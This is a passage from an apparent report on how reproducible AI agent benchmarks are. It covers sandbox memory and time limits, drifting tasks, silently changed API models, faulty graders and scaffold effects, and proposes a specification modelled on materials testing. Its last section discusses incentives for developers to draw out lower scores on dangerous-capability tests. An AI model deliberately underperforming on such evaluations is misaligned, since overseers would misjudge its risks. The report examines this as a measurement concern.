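In the appendices to the report by Seah and colleagues, the Canadian institute gives Model A's English score as 57.1%, while the French institute gives it as 60%, although both scores come from the same set of runs. The institutes may have treated the unassessable attempts differently. An interlaboratory study of the scoring alone could investigate such gaps with little effort, because several teams could judge the same recordings independently without rerunning an agent.

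The cybersecurity tests look more like an interlaboratory study. The agents had to find hidden text by exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, in tasks from two benchmarks, Cybench and Intercode. The three institutes agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per task, a temperature of 0.7 and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each institute then varied different settings, such as the temperature, the prompt or the tools available.

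This was an efficient way to divide the work, but it makes differences between institutes impossible to identify. If one institute's computers had lowered its scores slightly, the drop would have looked in the combined data like an effect of whichever setting that institute had changed. Seah and colleagues don't report scores by institute, and their main statistical model doesn't include institute as a variable. A table of each institute's baseline scores, with the number of runs, would have been more informative about reproducibility than the rest of the analysis.

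The exercise was therefore a joint experiment on methods, as the institutes had intended, and not an interlaboratory study in ASTM's sense. It still showed that the choice of benchmark affected success far more than any setting did. Removing one tool or changing the prompt made little difference overall, and doubling the token limit hardly helped. After about five attempts per task, further attempts barely reduced the uncertainty in the success rates.

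It also showed why laboratories might disagree. On one Intercode task, both agents failed all ten attempts. One agent could not download a file that the researchers could open in a web browser. A laboratory with a different network configuration might have recorded successes. In another task, four of ten attempts failed because the instructions gave the wrong file name. Laboratories that copied the task would reproduce this error, so they could agree on an incorrect result.

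A second team can also catch mistakes in the analysis. In the detailed results from Seah and colleagues, Model E got worse at higher temperatures and Model F was hardly affected. Their summary and UK AISI's announcement reverse the two models. An evaluator who followed the summary would adjust the wrong model's settings.

#### What a full study would need

According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the institutes now agree that evaluations should be repeatable in principle and that reports should allow others to replicate the results. The agreed points don't mention measuring how much results differ between laboratories.

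NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the network's first best-practice guide, says that evaluators should always score outputs in the same way, but that whether they should also use the same prompts and settings depends on their purpose. Identical prompts suit a test of the prompt itself, but getting a model's best performance may require a prompt tailored to it. The guide mostly leaves agents for later, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that the network will pay particular attention to them next.

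A study modelled on E691 could start with eight laboratories and three agents, one weak, one average and one strong. Each laboratory would run each agent through the full benchmark four times, for 96 runs in total, and submit its results before seeing anyone else's. This design is an inference from ASTM's rules, and no AI institute has proposed it in the sources discussed here.

The organisers would have to decide how much to share with the laboratories. If every laboratory received the same files and harness, the study would measure the effects of different computers, networks and staff. If each built its own harness from a written description, the study would also test the description. The second design is closer to how laboratories rebuild a robot's ramps and would probably reveal more disagreement. Organisers should also decide whether each laboratory may improve the prompts. If so, differences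 in skill and effort would add to the measured variation, as they did on SQuAD2.0.

### A reference agent for checking the test bench

A laboratory can't organise an international study every time it changes its software. Between studies, materials testers can do an easier check by measuring a reference material whose properties are already well known. ASTM notes that such materials are also convenient for interlaboratory studies because their uniformity is already established.

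The equivalent for software would be a reference agent with a fixed open-weight model, scaffold and settings. Several laboratories would first establish its normal score on a benchmark. A new laboratory would then run the agent before testing anything else, and an established one would rerun it after every change to the harness. This too is an inference from materials testing.

In the invented example, the repeatability limit was 4.2 points. If laboratory A's reference agent scored 60% in January and 53% in March, the 7-point drop would suggest a cause other than chance. The agent couldn't have changed, so the laboratory would look for the cause in its computers, sandbox or grader. With a check like this, Singapore could have noticed its low GSM8K score in the 2024 pilot without help from the other institutes.

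The check would miss some faults. In the third exercise, neither agent gained much from more than a million tokens per attempt. A laboratory that used one of them as its reference wouldn't notice if it accidentally set the limit at 2.5 million tokens instead of 5 million, although a stronger agent might need the extra tokens. Laboratories would therefore want several reference agents of different abilities, just as ASTM wants several materials, but an agent that always scores close to 0% or 100% would be of little use.

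If the reference agent scores 4 points too low, the laboratory should find and fix the fault rather than add 4 points to other agents' scores. The same fault might lower another agent's score by 10 points, or not at all.

A reference agent is useful only while laboratories can still run it. If it depends on a model that a company offers online, the company can withdraw the model, and then nobody can check a new test bench against the old results. Laboratories can keep an open-weight model indefinitely, but they may eventually have to run it with new software on new chips, and even small rounding differences can change what an agent does.

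The best precaution is for several laboratories to run the old reference agent and its successor side by side before the old one disappears, and to publish both sets of scores. The more consistent the gap between the two agents was across laboratories, the more reliably later readers could connect new results to old ones. Errors would still build up with each replacement. If each one added an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the combined error after four replacements would have a standard deviation of 2 points, so laboratories would want to keep each reference agent for as long as they could.

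## What has to be specified in a software test environment?

A laboratory that wants others to repeat its agent test can send them a container image, a file that holds the operating system, programs and data that every run starts with. But the image doesn't determine how much memory the sandbox has, how long the agent may work, what the agent will find on the internet, or how a model on a company's server behaves that day.

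### How much memory should an agent get?

Anthropic ran into this problem when its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (Anthropic, February 2026) reports that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability.

The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processor capacity for each task, but container software takes two numbers for each resource, a guaranteed allocation that it reserves in advance and a hard limit above which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so even a momentary spike in memory use could end a run. The leaderboard's sandbox provider let containers exceed the recommendation temporarily.

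Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six settings, from strict enforcement to no limit, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. It gives figures for three of the settings.

| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Up to three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | No clear difference (p = 0.40) |
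| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Up to three times the recommended amount, the extra resources mainly prevented spurious crashes. Scores barely changed, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the extra resources made some tasks easier. Between the threefold setting and no limit, the crash rate fell by only 1.6 points, while the success rate rose by almost 4. Even if every avoided crash had become a success, about 2 points of the gain would need another explanation.

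One task, which involves fitting a statistical model called a Bayesian network, suggests how memory limits can affect which agents do well. Some AI models begin by installing a large collection of data-science packages. This works if there is plenty of memory, but under a tight limit the sandbox runs out of memory before the agent has written any code. Other models write the mathematical code from scratch and need much less. The limit therefore affects whether the test favours agents that use little memory or agents that make good use of memory-intensive tools.

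The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Across 227 problems with ten attempts each, five times the baseline memory raised the score by 1.54 points.

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks state both the guaranteed resource allocation and the hard limit for every task. The gap between them should be wide enough to absorb brief spikes but narrow enough that scores at the two ends "fall within noise of each other". On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the recommended amount met this condition. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points until evaluators document and match their settings.

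Stating both numbers is good advice, but the rule for choosing them could let a laboratory justify a wider gap by running fewer attempts, because smaller experiments have more noise. Evaluators could avoid this by first deciding how large a difference they can tolerate, say 1 point, and then running enough attempts to rule out anything larger.

### Terminal-Bench 4.0 and the time limit

Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method for version 4.0, and the engineer who devised it ran the calibration. He gave the tasks far more time, memory and processor capacity than they needed, so the maintainers could choose settings that no longer affected the final scores. This work led to the flat limit of eight hours per task. According to Terminal-Bench, leading models now rarely or never run out of time.

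Sonnet 5 was a partial exception. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5, and sometimes reached the time limit or the maximum answer length. Limits that leave ample room for the models used in calibration may still constrain a model that uses more tokens.

The maintainers also fixed 19 tasks with unclear instructions or unreliable environments and graders, and removed eight. Two of the eight had become too easy, two led models to refuse, two had public solutions, and two had unresolved problems with quality or compatibility. Because the tasks and resources changed, the maintainers require new runs instead of carrying over scores from version 3.0.

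Time limits had mattered a lot in earlier versions. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 had run out of time. At the standard limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex scaffold than in Terminus-2. When the researchers extended the limits up to 32-fold, most of the gap disappeared. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Much of the apparent difference in ability was therefore due to speed.

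A score under a long time limit doesn't show how fast the agent worked, which some users care about. Evaluators can provide this information by recording how long each successful attempt took. If an agent solved 70 tasks under an eight-hour limit, 50 of them within the first hour, readers can estimate its score under a one-hour limit without another run. The estimate could be too low if the agent would have worked faster knowing the limit was shorter.

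### Packages and websites that change

A task can also break after its release even if nobody edits it. If the instructions for building a sandbox specify the latest version of a package, a laboratory that builds it in March may get different software from one that builds it in October. Buchanan and colleagues call this task drift. They repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, and 12 of these had drifted because of changes in packages, online services or web pages.

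Changes to websites can also break graders. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined 46 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer. Thirteen no longer worked because websites had changed their layout, addresses or functions, while the grader still checked for parts of the old pages. They estimate that this lowered one leading agent's score by 28 percentage points. That is probably an upper limit, because 13 out of 46 is also 28%, so the estimate is right only if the agent would otherwise have passed every broken task.

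They recommend stating exact package versions and freezing the environment at release. For websites, this means running a private copy or giving agents a fixed collection of documents. BrowseComp, a test of web research, uses the live web, so its results depend on what the search service returns that day. BrowseComp-Plus uses a fixed collection of checked documents instead. Zhu, Sun and colleagues point out that sharing a search tool doesn't make conditions equal if the pages behind it can change.

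Private copies need testing too. WebArena, another benchmark, has its own websites, but a limit on how often agents could send requests to them made some tasks unsolvable.

The simplest check for drift is to rerun the reference solution regularly. If it used to pass and now fails, something in the environment or the grader has changed. This check won't reveal changes that make the task easier or that affect only other valid solutions.

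### When the model is on someone else's server

Most evaluators reach commercial models through an API, which lets their software send requests to a company's servers but doesn't let them inspect the model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) notes that providers may change a model to save money, improve safety or update their infrastructure, often without notice. Some changes are accidental, as in 2025, when bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them. At the peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

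*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 model endpoints (addresses at which a provider offers a model) every hour for more than four months. It found 37 suspected changes, 34 of which affected open-weight models. A laboratory that uses an open-weight model as its reference agent should therefore run its own copy, because a hosted version may change even when the published files don't.

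The choice of provider can matter more than any of the settings discussed so far. Epoch AI, a research group, considers bugs and instability at API providers the largest source of evaluation errors. It tested the open model GLM-4.6 on difficult science questions through 15 providers. The Decoder reported that the model scored about 80% through two of them and less than 40% through two others. The causes included cut-off answers, limits on the number of requests, and lower token limits than the providers had advertised. An agent makes many requests per task, so it has more chances to encounter such an error than the model did on each of these single questions.

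Chauvin and colleagues offer a cheap way to detect changes to a model. At the lowest temperature, a model usually begins its answer to a given prompt with the same token every time. But for a few prompts, the two most likely tokens have almost the same probability, and the answer switches between them. Even a slight change to the model can make one of them clearly more likely. The researchers send random prompts three times each and keep those that get more than one answer. Later they send these prompts again and check whether the mix of answers has changed. This costs about a thirtieth as much as comparable methods, and suitable prompts were easy to find for most of the 131 endpoints they tried.

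Agent evaluators could run this check before and after each trial to detect whether something had changed. They would have to rerun some tasks to find out whether the change affected the agent's work.

#### Speed as a test condition

If a task has a time limit, a slow server leaves the agent with fewer steps. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because of server traffic, although it hasn't measured the effect. This variation is another reason to spread runs over several days.

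A specification for tests of desktop agents should also state the delay between an agent's action and the next screenshot. In *CUA-SPEEDRUN*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate a desktop by looking at screenshots and sending clicks and keystrokes. Cutting the delay from 2 or 3 seconds to less than 30 milliseconds could make the agents slower overall, because the faster system sometimes took the screenshot before the program had reacted. In one run, GPT-6 Astra opened a "Save As" window, didn't see it in the screenshot and had to look again 5.8 seconds later.

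### Whose failure was it?

In an analysis of failures on Terminal-Bench, Buchanan and colleagues excluded about 27% of attempts because of infrastructure errors such as crashed sandboxes and interrupted connections. How an evaluator counts that many errors can decide the result. If an agent passed 60 of 100 attempts and another 27 ended in infrastructure errors, it would score 60% with the errors counted as failures and 82% with them excluded.

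Either figure can be unfair. Counting the errors as failures penalizes the agent for a bad connection, while leaving them out can inflate its score, because errors may be more common on tasks it would have failed. In Anthropic's experiment, for example, most of the runs that crashed under the strict memory limit would have failed even with more memory. If the agent didn't cause the error, rerunning the affected attempts is better than counting or excluding them.

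Several recent benchmarks have written rules for making this decision:

- *Context2Agent Bench* (2026), which tests customer-support agents, checks for faults in a fixed order. The first check is for a sandbox timeout, a grader error or a provider that stalled for more than 90 seconds. Only after ruling these out do its evaluators consider whether the agent was at fault.
- The evaluators in *From Evidence to Action* (2026) retry brief connection errors a limited number of times, but they never automatically repeat an action with consequences. An agent that exhausts its budget through its own behaviour fails. They also report how many planned runs they could score, which was 2,062 out of 2,073 in one set of experiments.
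- Aggarwal and colleagues retry infrastructure failures and score agent failures. They start the clock when the agent receives its instruction and exclude the time needed to prepare the sandbox and grade the result.

Some errors are partly the agent's fault and partly the test environment's. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), which describes the AI company DeepSeek's sandbox system, reports that an agent searched every folder on its computer for some text. The search reached a special system file, triggered a bug and crashed the kernel, the core of the operating system. The command was clumsy but ordinary, and a sound sandbox would have survived it. In another case, an agent was supposed to attack a separate target machine but ran the attack in its own container and crashed that instead. This crash looks much more like the agent's failure.

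Judging from the cases above, a workable rule is to count a crash as the agent's failure if the agent broke an instruction or a stated limit, and otherwise as a fault in the test bench. For unclear cases, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends differential testing, in which evaluators change one part, such as the sandbox, and check whether the agent still fails. It also recommends that a named person approve any decision that changes a reported result.

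Requests rejected by a provider's content filter need a separate category. Zhu, Sun and colleagues explain that the filter can reject a request before it reaches the model, and a grader that looks only at the final answer will record a failed task. Someone buying the complete service may want to count this as a failure, but it is weak evidence about the model's ability.

### Faulty tasks and graders

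A perfectly stable sandbox is no help if the task is impossible or the grader is wrong. Zhu, Jin and colleagues treat these problems as failures of task validity and outcome validity. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the grader passes all successful attempts and no others. Their Agentic Benchmark Checklist turns both conditions into specific checks, such as whether old data remain in the sandbox and whether someone has run a reference solution.

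Of the ten popular benchmarks assessed with the checklist, seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results. On τ-bench's airline tasks, an agent that did nothing would score 38%, because the right response to 38% of the requests is to leave the booking unchanged. An agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%.

The checklist also helped repair CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark. In some tasks, an agent had to extract information from a database by making it pause. The grader counted an attempt as successful if the pause command appeared in the database's log, even if the database had never carried it out. This error inflated success rates by 32.5 percentage points.

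Audits in 2026 found that such faults are still common.

| Audit | Tasks examined | Share found faulty |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February | 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the model o3 didn't solve consistently | 59.4% |
| OpenAI, July | All 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro | 27.4% or 34.1%, depending on the reviewers |
| Shi and colleagues, September | The hardest tasks from more than 30 benchmarks | About a third |
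| Buchanan and colleagues, November | All 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 31% |

The figures aren't directly comparable, because two of the audits selected tasks that agents often failed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, so the 59.4% amounts to about 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the benchmark.

In many of these tasks, the grader's tests required something that the instruction didn't mention. One SWE-bench Verified task is to make a program read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution that gives the function any other name fails. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* also reports tests that cover so little that an incomplete repair can pass. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February and withdrew the recommendation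 in July.

Models can pass faulty tasks, so their scores can exceed the share of tasks that are sound. Leading models pass 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro. If about 30% of its tasks are broken, the models must be passing at least a third of the broken ones, whether through weak tests, lucky guesses or prior knowledge of the answer.

Repairing faulty tasks can change agents' scores much more than their ranking. After Buchanan and colleagues corrected Terminal-Bench 2.0, the average pass rate on a task about writing one file that works in two programming languages rose from 5% to 80%. On another task it fell from 53% to 37%, because the old grader was missing its answer key and accepted wrong answers. Across 19 agents, overall scores moved by up to 12 points, but no agent moved more than three places in the ranking.

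When an instruction and a grader don't match, the maintainers can change either. The AI company Z.ai, which published its own corrected version of Terminal-Bench 2.0, usually added the grader's unstated requirement to the instruction. Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the grader to accept any correct solution. Changing the grader is usually better, because a more detailed instruction may give away part of the answer. But a real requirement, such as leaving a database file untouched, belongs in the instruction.

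#### One harness for many benchmarks

Shared software can remove some of these differences between laboratories. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, converted more than 80 benchmarks to Harbor's format, which supports 22 agents. If every benchmark had its own harness, connecting each agent to each benchmark would take at least 1,760 integrations, but with a common format it takes about 102. They also ran the same agents on the original and converted benchmarks to check that the scores agreed.

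Laboratories that share a harness also share its mistakes. In four converted tasks from the benchmark GAIA2, the adapter never triggered the events that the grader was waiting for, so every agent ran out of time. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, reports that it found several problems in Harbor during its first large runs and contributed corrections. Each correction then reaches every laboratory that uses the harness.

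Evaluators can also test the harness without an agent. Aggarwal and colleagues wrote a program that sends known clicks and keystrokes to a sandbox and compares them with what the sandbox receives. The program found input errors in several widely used tools.

### A worked specification

The specification below applies the layout of a robot standard to an invented coding task, in which an agent fixes a bug in a small Python library that miscalculates dates. No standards body has published such a document, and the numbers are examples.

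In ASTM's ramp test, the clearance width W sets the other dimensions. The corresponding quantity here is M, the most memory that the reference solution and the grader use. The guaranteed allocation is 1.5 times M, the margin that Buchanan and colleagues used in their repairs, and the hard limit is three times the guaranteed allocation, following Anthropic. If M is 2 GB, the sandbox gets 3 GB guaranteed and a hard limit of 9 GB.

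| Condition | Requirement | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Starting files | One published image with a checksum (a short code that reveals any alteration); a fresh copy for each repetition | Fixed |
| Packages | Exact versions, stored with the image | Fixed |
| Memory | 1.5M guaranteed, 4.5M hard limit | Fixed |
| Processor | Two cores guaranteed, four at most | Fixed; chip model recorded |
| Network | Access only to the model and the stored packages | Fixed |
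| Instruction and grader | Published text and code, with version numbers | Fixed |
| Folder names and example dates | Drawn from a published list of 30 variants | Randomized |
| Starting times | Spread over at least three days | Randomized and recorded |
| Scaffold and model settings | Exact version, checksum and settings | Fixed |
| Model | Own copy where possible; otherwise provider, version name and date | Fixed for an own copy; otherwise recorded, with a check for changes before and after |
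| Model speed | Tokens per second and length of any delays | Recorded |
| Time | Two hours from delivery of the instruction | Limit fixed; time used recorded |

Before the trial, the tester confirms that the reference solution passes, that an untouched sandbox fails, and that a second correct solution, written by someone who hasn't seen the grader, also passes.

**Procedure.** The agent attempts the task 30 times, once with each variant. Agents being compared get the same 30 variants. Any change to the model, scaffold or settings creates a new configuration, even if it is the kind of subtle software change that ASTM's ramp standard exempts.

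**Metric.** The tester reports the number of successes, the lower confidence bound and the median time of the successful attempts.

A run fails if the model gives a wrong result, runs out of time, exceeds the memory limit or damages the sandbox against instructions. A refusal also counts as a failure, but the tester lists it separately.

If part of the test bench (the provider, sandbox or grader) fails through no fault of the agent, the tester repeats the attempt with the same variant and publishes the reason. If more than three of the 30 attempts need repeating, the tester stops the trial and repairs the test bench.

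**Comparisons.** Testers may not compare results obtained with different memory limits, time limits, network access or grader versions.

The two-hour limit and the memory multiples are only starting points. Before publishing the specification, its developers would run several agents with much more time and memory to see whether the limits affect the scores. They would also have to check that the 30 variants are equally difficult. An unusual date could make the fault harder to find, and then the randomization would change the task as well as its appearance.

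### Does tight control make the test unrealistic?

A programmer's agent normally has internet access and may encounter a package that changed yesterday. The specification above rules out internet access and package changes, so the test does not measure how well an agent finds current documentation or recovers from a broken installation. Two agents could therefore score the same in the sandbox but perform quite differently at work.

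This objection is partly right, but live conditions aren't always more realistic. When websites used in OSWorld changed, the grader still checked for the old pages and failed agents on results that no user would have regarded as failures. A controlled test also doesn't need tight resource limits. If programmers usually have 32 GB of memory, a benchmark can fix the limit at 32 GB, which is just as reproducible as 3 GB and closer to their working conditions.

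Zhu, Sun and colleagues compare a controlled agent test to a wind tunnel, where engineers can compare two wings fairly because the airflow is the same for both. The measurements don't guarantee performance in untested conditions, which is also why NIST embeds its robot apparatus in realistic scenarios.

Agent evaluators could add a smaller live test to the controlled one. As in the robot comparisons by Dasari and colleagues, a baseline agent would run alongside the new one, so that both used the same websites and packages. Another laboratory couldn't reproduce the individual scores a month later, but it could check whether the new agent still outperformed the baseline. For a coding agent that mostly works within a company's own files, the live test could supplement the controlled one. For an agent that researches current events, the live test should carry more weight, because a fixed collection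 of documents leaves out much of the job.

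## Who operates the system under test, and how much does that matter?

The specification for the date-fixing task requires testers to record the exact scaffold but does not prescribe one. Robot testers face a similar choice about who operates the robot. A response robot does little without an operator, so its score measures the two together, and a beginner can get even an excellent robot stuck on the first ramp.

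### The developer's best operator

NIST has each developer choose an "expert" operator, treats the expert's score as the best the robot can do, and warns developers not to promise buyers more than that. This assumes that "all incentives are aligned". The developer wants a high score, so it will send its best operator, and the testers don't have to find or train one.

If NIST instead had one neutral person drive every robot, that person would probably know some control units better than others, and the scores would partly measure that familiarity.

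The expert's score also gives other operators a target. In NIST's training events, operators typically take ten tests of 5 or 10 minutes each and calculate how many tasks they complete per minute. NIST sets the expert's rate at 100%. If the expert completes 20 tasks in ten minutes and a trainee completes 12, the trainee's proficiency is 60%. Because both use the same model of robot, the gap reflects the operator's skill. User communities can base proficiency bands on these percentages.

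Buyers can also check a new robot by keeping the operator the same. When the robot arrives, the expert repeats the tests that led to the purchase. NIST suggests that the robot should reach at least 80% of the original score.

An expert's score may be a poor guide for a squad that has little time to practise. Suppose experts complete 20 tasks with robot A and 16 with robot B, while ordinary bomb technicians average 8 with A and 12 with B. Robot A would rank first on expert scores, but most squads would get more done with B.

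### Workload when the robot does some of the driving

NIST encourages automatic features, such as the ability of a robot to right itself after a fall. Testers score robots with these features in the usual way, but they also record the percentage of time the operator spends interacting with the system. Two robots might both complete 30 repetitions in 20 minutes, but one operator might be busy 95% of the time and the other 30%. NIST calls this percentage a rough measure of workload. It would probably miss the effort of an operator who watches the screen anxiously without touching the controls.

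In most agent evaluations, nobody steers the agent during the run, so this percentage would be zero. Testers influence the run beforehand, when they choose the scaffold, prompts, tools and spending limit. The nearest equivalent to workload is the resources the agent uses and the time its user spends waiting.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that changing the scaffold around a coding model altered its pass rate by at most 8 percentage points, but altered the number of tokens per solved task by a factor of up to 40. A leaderboard that showed only pass rates would make some of these scaffolds look almost interchangeable.

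The comparison with operators is imperfect, because a fire service has to supply its own operator, while a company that buys a coding agent usually gets the scaffold with it. So the developer's score may be closer to what the buyer will experience, although the buyer still writes the instructions and sets the budget.

### Changing the scaffold but not the model

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for 21,730 attempts in total. For two of the benchmarks, they compared a scaffold built for the benchmark with a general-purpose one. The specialised scaffold scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The general-purpose scaffold was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

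On the full SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI reports that switching scaffolds changes scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) finds a median gap of 15.6 points between the best and worst scaffold for models that appear on the public SWE-bench leaderboard with at least two scaffolds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears with nine and solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks, depending on the scaffold. When a team resubmitted the same model and scaffold later, the score typically moved by 5.4 points, so ordinary variation probably explains only part of the gap, though this comparison rests on just five pairs.

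Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, predicted before running a controlled test that better models would depend less on their scaffolds, but this held only on the benchmark's easiest level. On the next level, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from structured scaffolds, and the choice of scaffold changed one model's accuracy by as much as 28 points.

A more elaborate scaffold doesn't always help, though. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds about half the time. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares METR's general-purpose scaffolds with those that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models. METR resampled its results many times to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7%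 of the samples for Opus 4.5, and Codex did so in 14.5% for GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Claude Code and Codex did no better in METR's test, possibly because people mostly use them interactively and check the work as it proceeds, and the test had no one in that role. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, although there was no user to reply.

The choice of scaffold can affect which tasks an agent solves even when the scores are equal. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Opus 4.5 solved 82.1% of 39 CORE-Bench tasks with each of two scaffolds, but the outcomes differed on 12 tasks. It must have solved six tasks with only the first scaffold and six with only the second, although some of these differences could be due to chance.

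#### Does the scaffold matter as much as the model?

Epoch AI concludes that performance on SWE-bench Verified depends as much on the scaffold as on the model's raw capabilities. But Shi and colleagues analyzed 54 benchmarks and found that the gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times as large as the gap between the best and worst scaffolds.

The choice of models and scaffolds probably accounts for much of this disagreement. Shi and colleagues tested eight models, ranging from the small GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6, and a wider range of models makes the scaffold appear to matter less. They ran each model only in Terminus-2 and in its own developer's scaffold, so they had few chances to see a model and scaffold that work poorly together. They also estimated average effects, so a scaffold that raised one model's score by 10 points and lowered another's by 10 would show no effect.

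A buyer choosing between a small model and a leading one should probably look at the model first, but the scaffold could easily determine the result of a comparison between two leading models.

### A common scaffold or each developer's best?

The choice of scaffold can even reverse a ranking. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) ran several models on SWE-Bench Pro in Terminus-2 and compared the results with the developers' reported scores. It also ran the OpenAI models in Codex.

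| Model | Developer's reported score | Codex | Terminus-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | 54.7% | 50.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 50.7% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.4% | 52.1% | 37.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4% | – | 56.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.6% | – | 51.4% |

In Terminus-2, Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5.4 by 6.2 points. In the developers' own figures, it trails by 4.3.

By NIST's figures, GPT-5.4 in Terminus-2 reached 92% of its performance in Codex, while GPT-5.4 nano reached only 72%. Part of the gap may reflect speed. CAIS allowed 100 minutes per task, and Buchanan and colleagues found on another benchmark that longer limits removed most of the difference between these two scaffolds. Opus 4.6 did better in Terminus-2 than in its developer's own test, so a developer's figure isn't always the highest a model can reach.

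The case for a common scaffold is that it makes differences easier to attribute to the models. It also prevents developers from tuning a scaffold to the benchmark, a risk that Epoch AI sees in customised set-ups. A second laboratory can also repeat the test without a company's private software.

But a common scaffold isn't necessarily neutral. On a web-browsing benchmark, Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better in the BrowserUse scaffold, while OpenAI's did better in SeeAct. Making either one the standard would favour one company's models. A common scaffold can also become outdated. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, scores rose significantly after a February 2026 upgrade to the scaffold, environments and token limits. Epoch AI gave the benchmark a new version number, retested key models and removed the older results from its main graph.

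If each developer uses its best scaffold, the test measures what customers can buy and gives credit for good engineering around the model. This is also closer to how NIST tests robots. But a high score may reflect more tuning or more attempts rather than a better model. For Terminal-Bench, Epoch AI lists only the best combination of model and scaffold for each model, so a model that many teams submit has more chances to do well. If a model were equally good in five scaffolds and scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of the five would be about 1.7 points too high on average. A fresh run of the winning combination would remove this bias.

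Zhu and colleagues liken the two approaches to bench-testing an engine and timing a Formula 1 car over a lap. Both measurements are valid, but a faster lap doesn't prove the car has a better engine.

| Scaffold | What the score can support | What it can't support alone |
|---|---|---|
| One common scaffold | Model A beats model B in this scaffold | Model A is better in general |
| Several common scaffolds | Model A tends to beat model B in scaffolds like these | Model A is part of the better product |
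| Each developer's best | Product A beats product B | Model A is better than model B |

#### Why more tasks won't settle it

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, calculate how far a benchmark's ranking of models would hold up with other tasks and scaffolds. They use a reliability coefficient that runs from 0 (the ranking is all noise) to 1 (it reflects only lasting differences between models):

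reliability = M ÷ (M + T/t + S/s + R/(t × s))

M is the variance from lasting differences between models. T is the variance from differences in which tasks suit each model, and S is the variance from differences in which scaffolds suit each model. R is the remaining variance. The benchmark has t tasks and s scaffolds.

Adding tasks shrinks T/t and R/(t × s), but it leaves S/s unchanged. If M and S are equal, a benchmark with one scaffold can't exceed a reliability of 0.50, even with infinitely many tasks. Two scaffolds raise the limit to 0.67, and four raise it to 0.80. ASTM's advice to recruit more laboratories rather than collect more results from each one follows the same logic.

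Across the nine benchmarks in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking complete systems, but from 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking the models inside them. Unlimited extra tasks would have raised reliability for models by at most about 0.10, so Hardy and colleagues recommend testing models in several scaffolds. Their estimates for individual benchmarks are imprecise because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, but the limit on what extra tasks can achieve follows from the reliability formula.

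### When the developer may prefer a low score

Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the effort to draw out a system's best performance. NIST can leave elicitation to robot developers because they want high scores, as AI developers do on a coding benchmark. But AI developers may not want a high score on a test of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, because it might delay the model's release or oblige them to add expensive safeguards.

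This argument is about incentives and doesn't show that any developer has held back on purpose. Developers also have incentives not to hold back. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that they may improve their reputations by accepting credible outside scrutiny and showing how they respond to weaknesses. A developer that overlooks a dangerous capability could also face serious consequences later.

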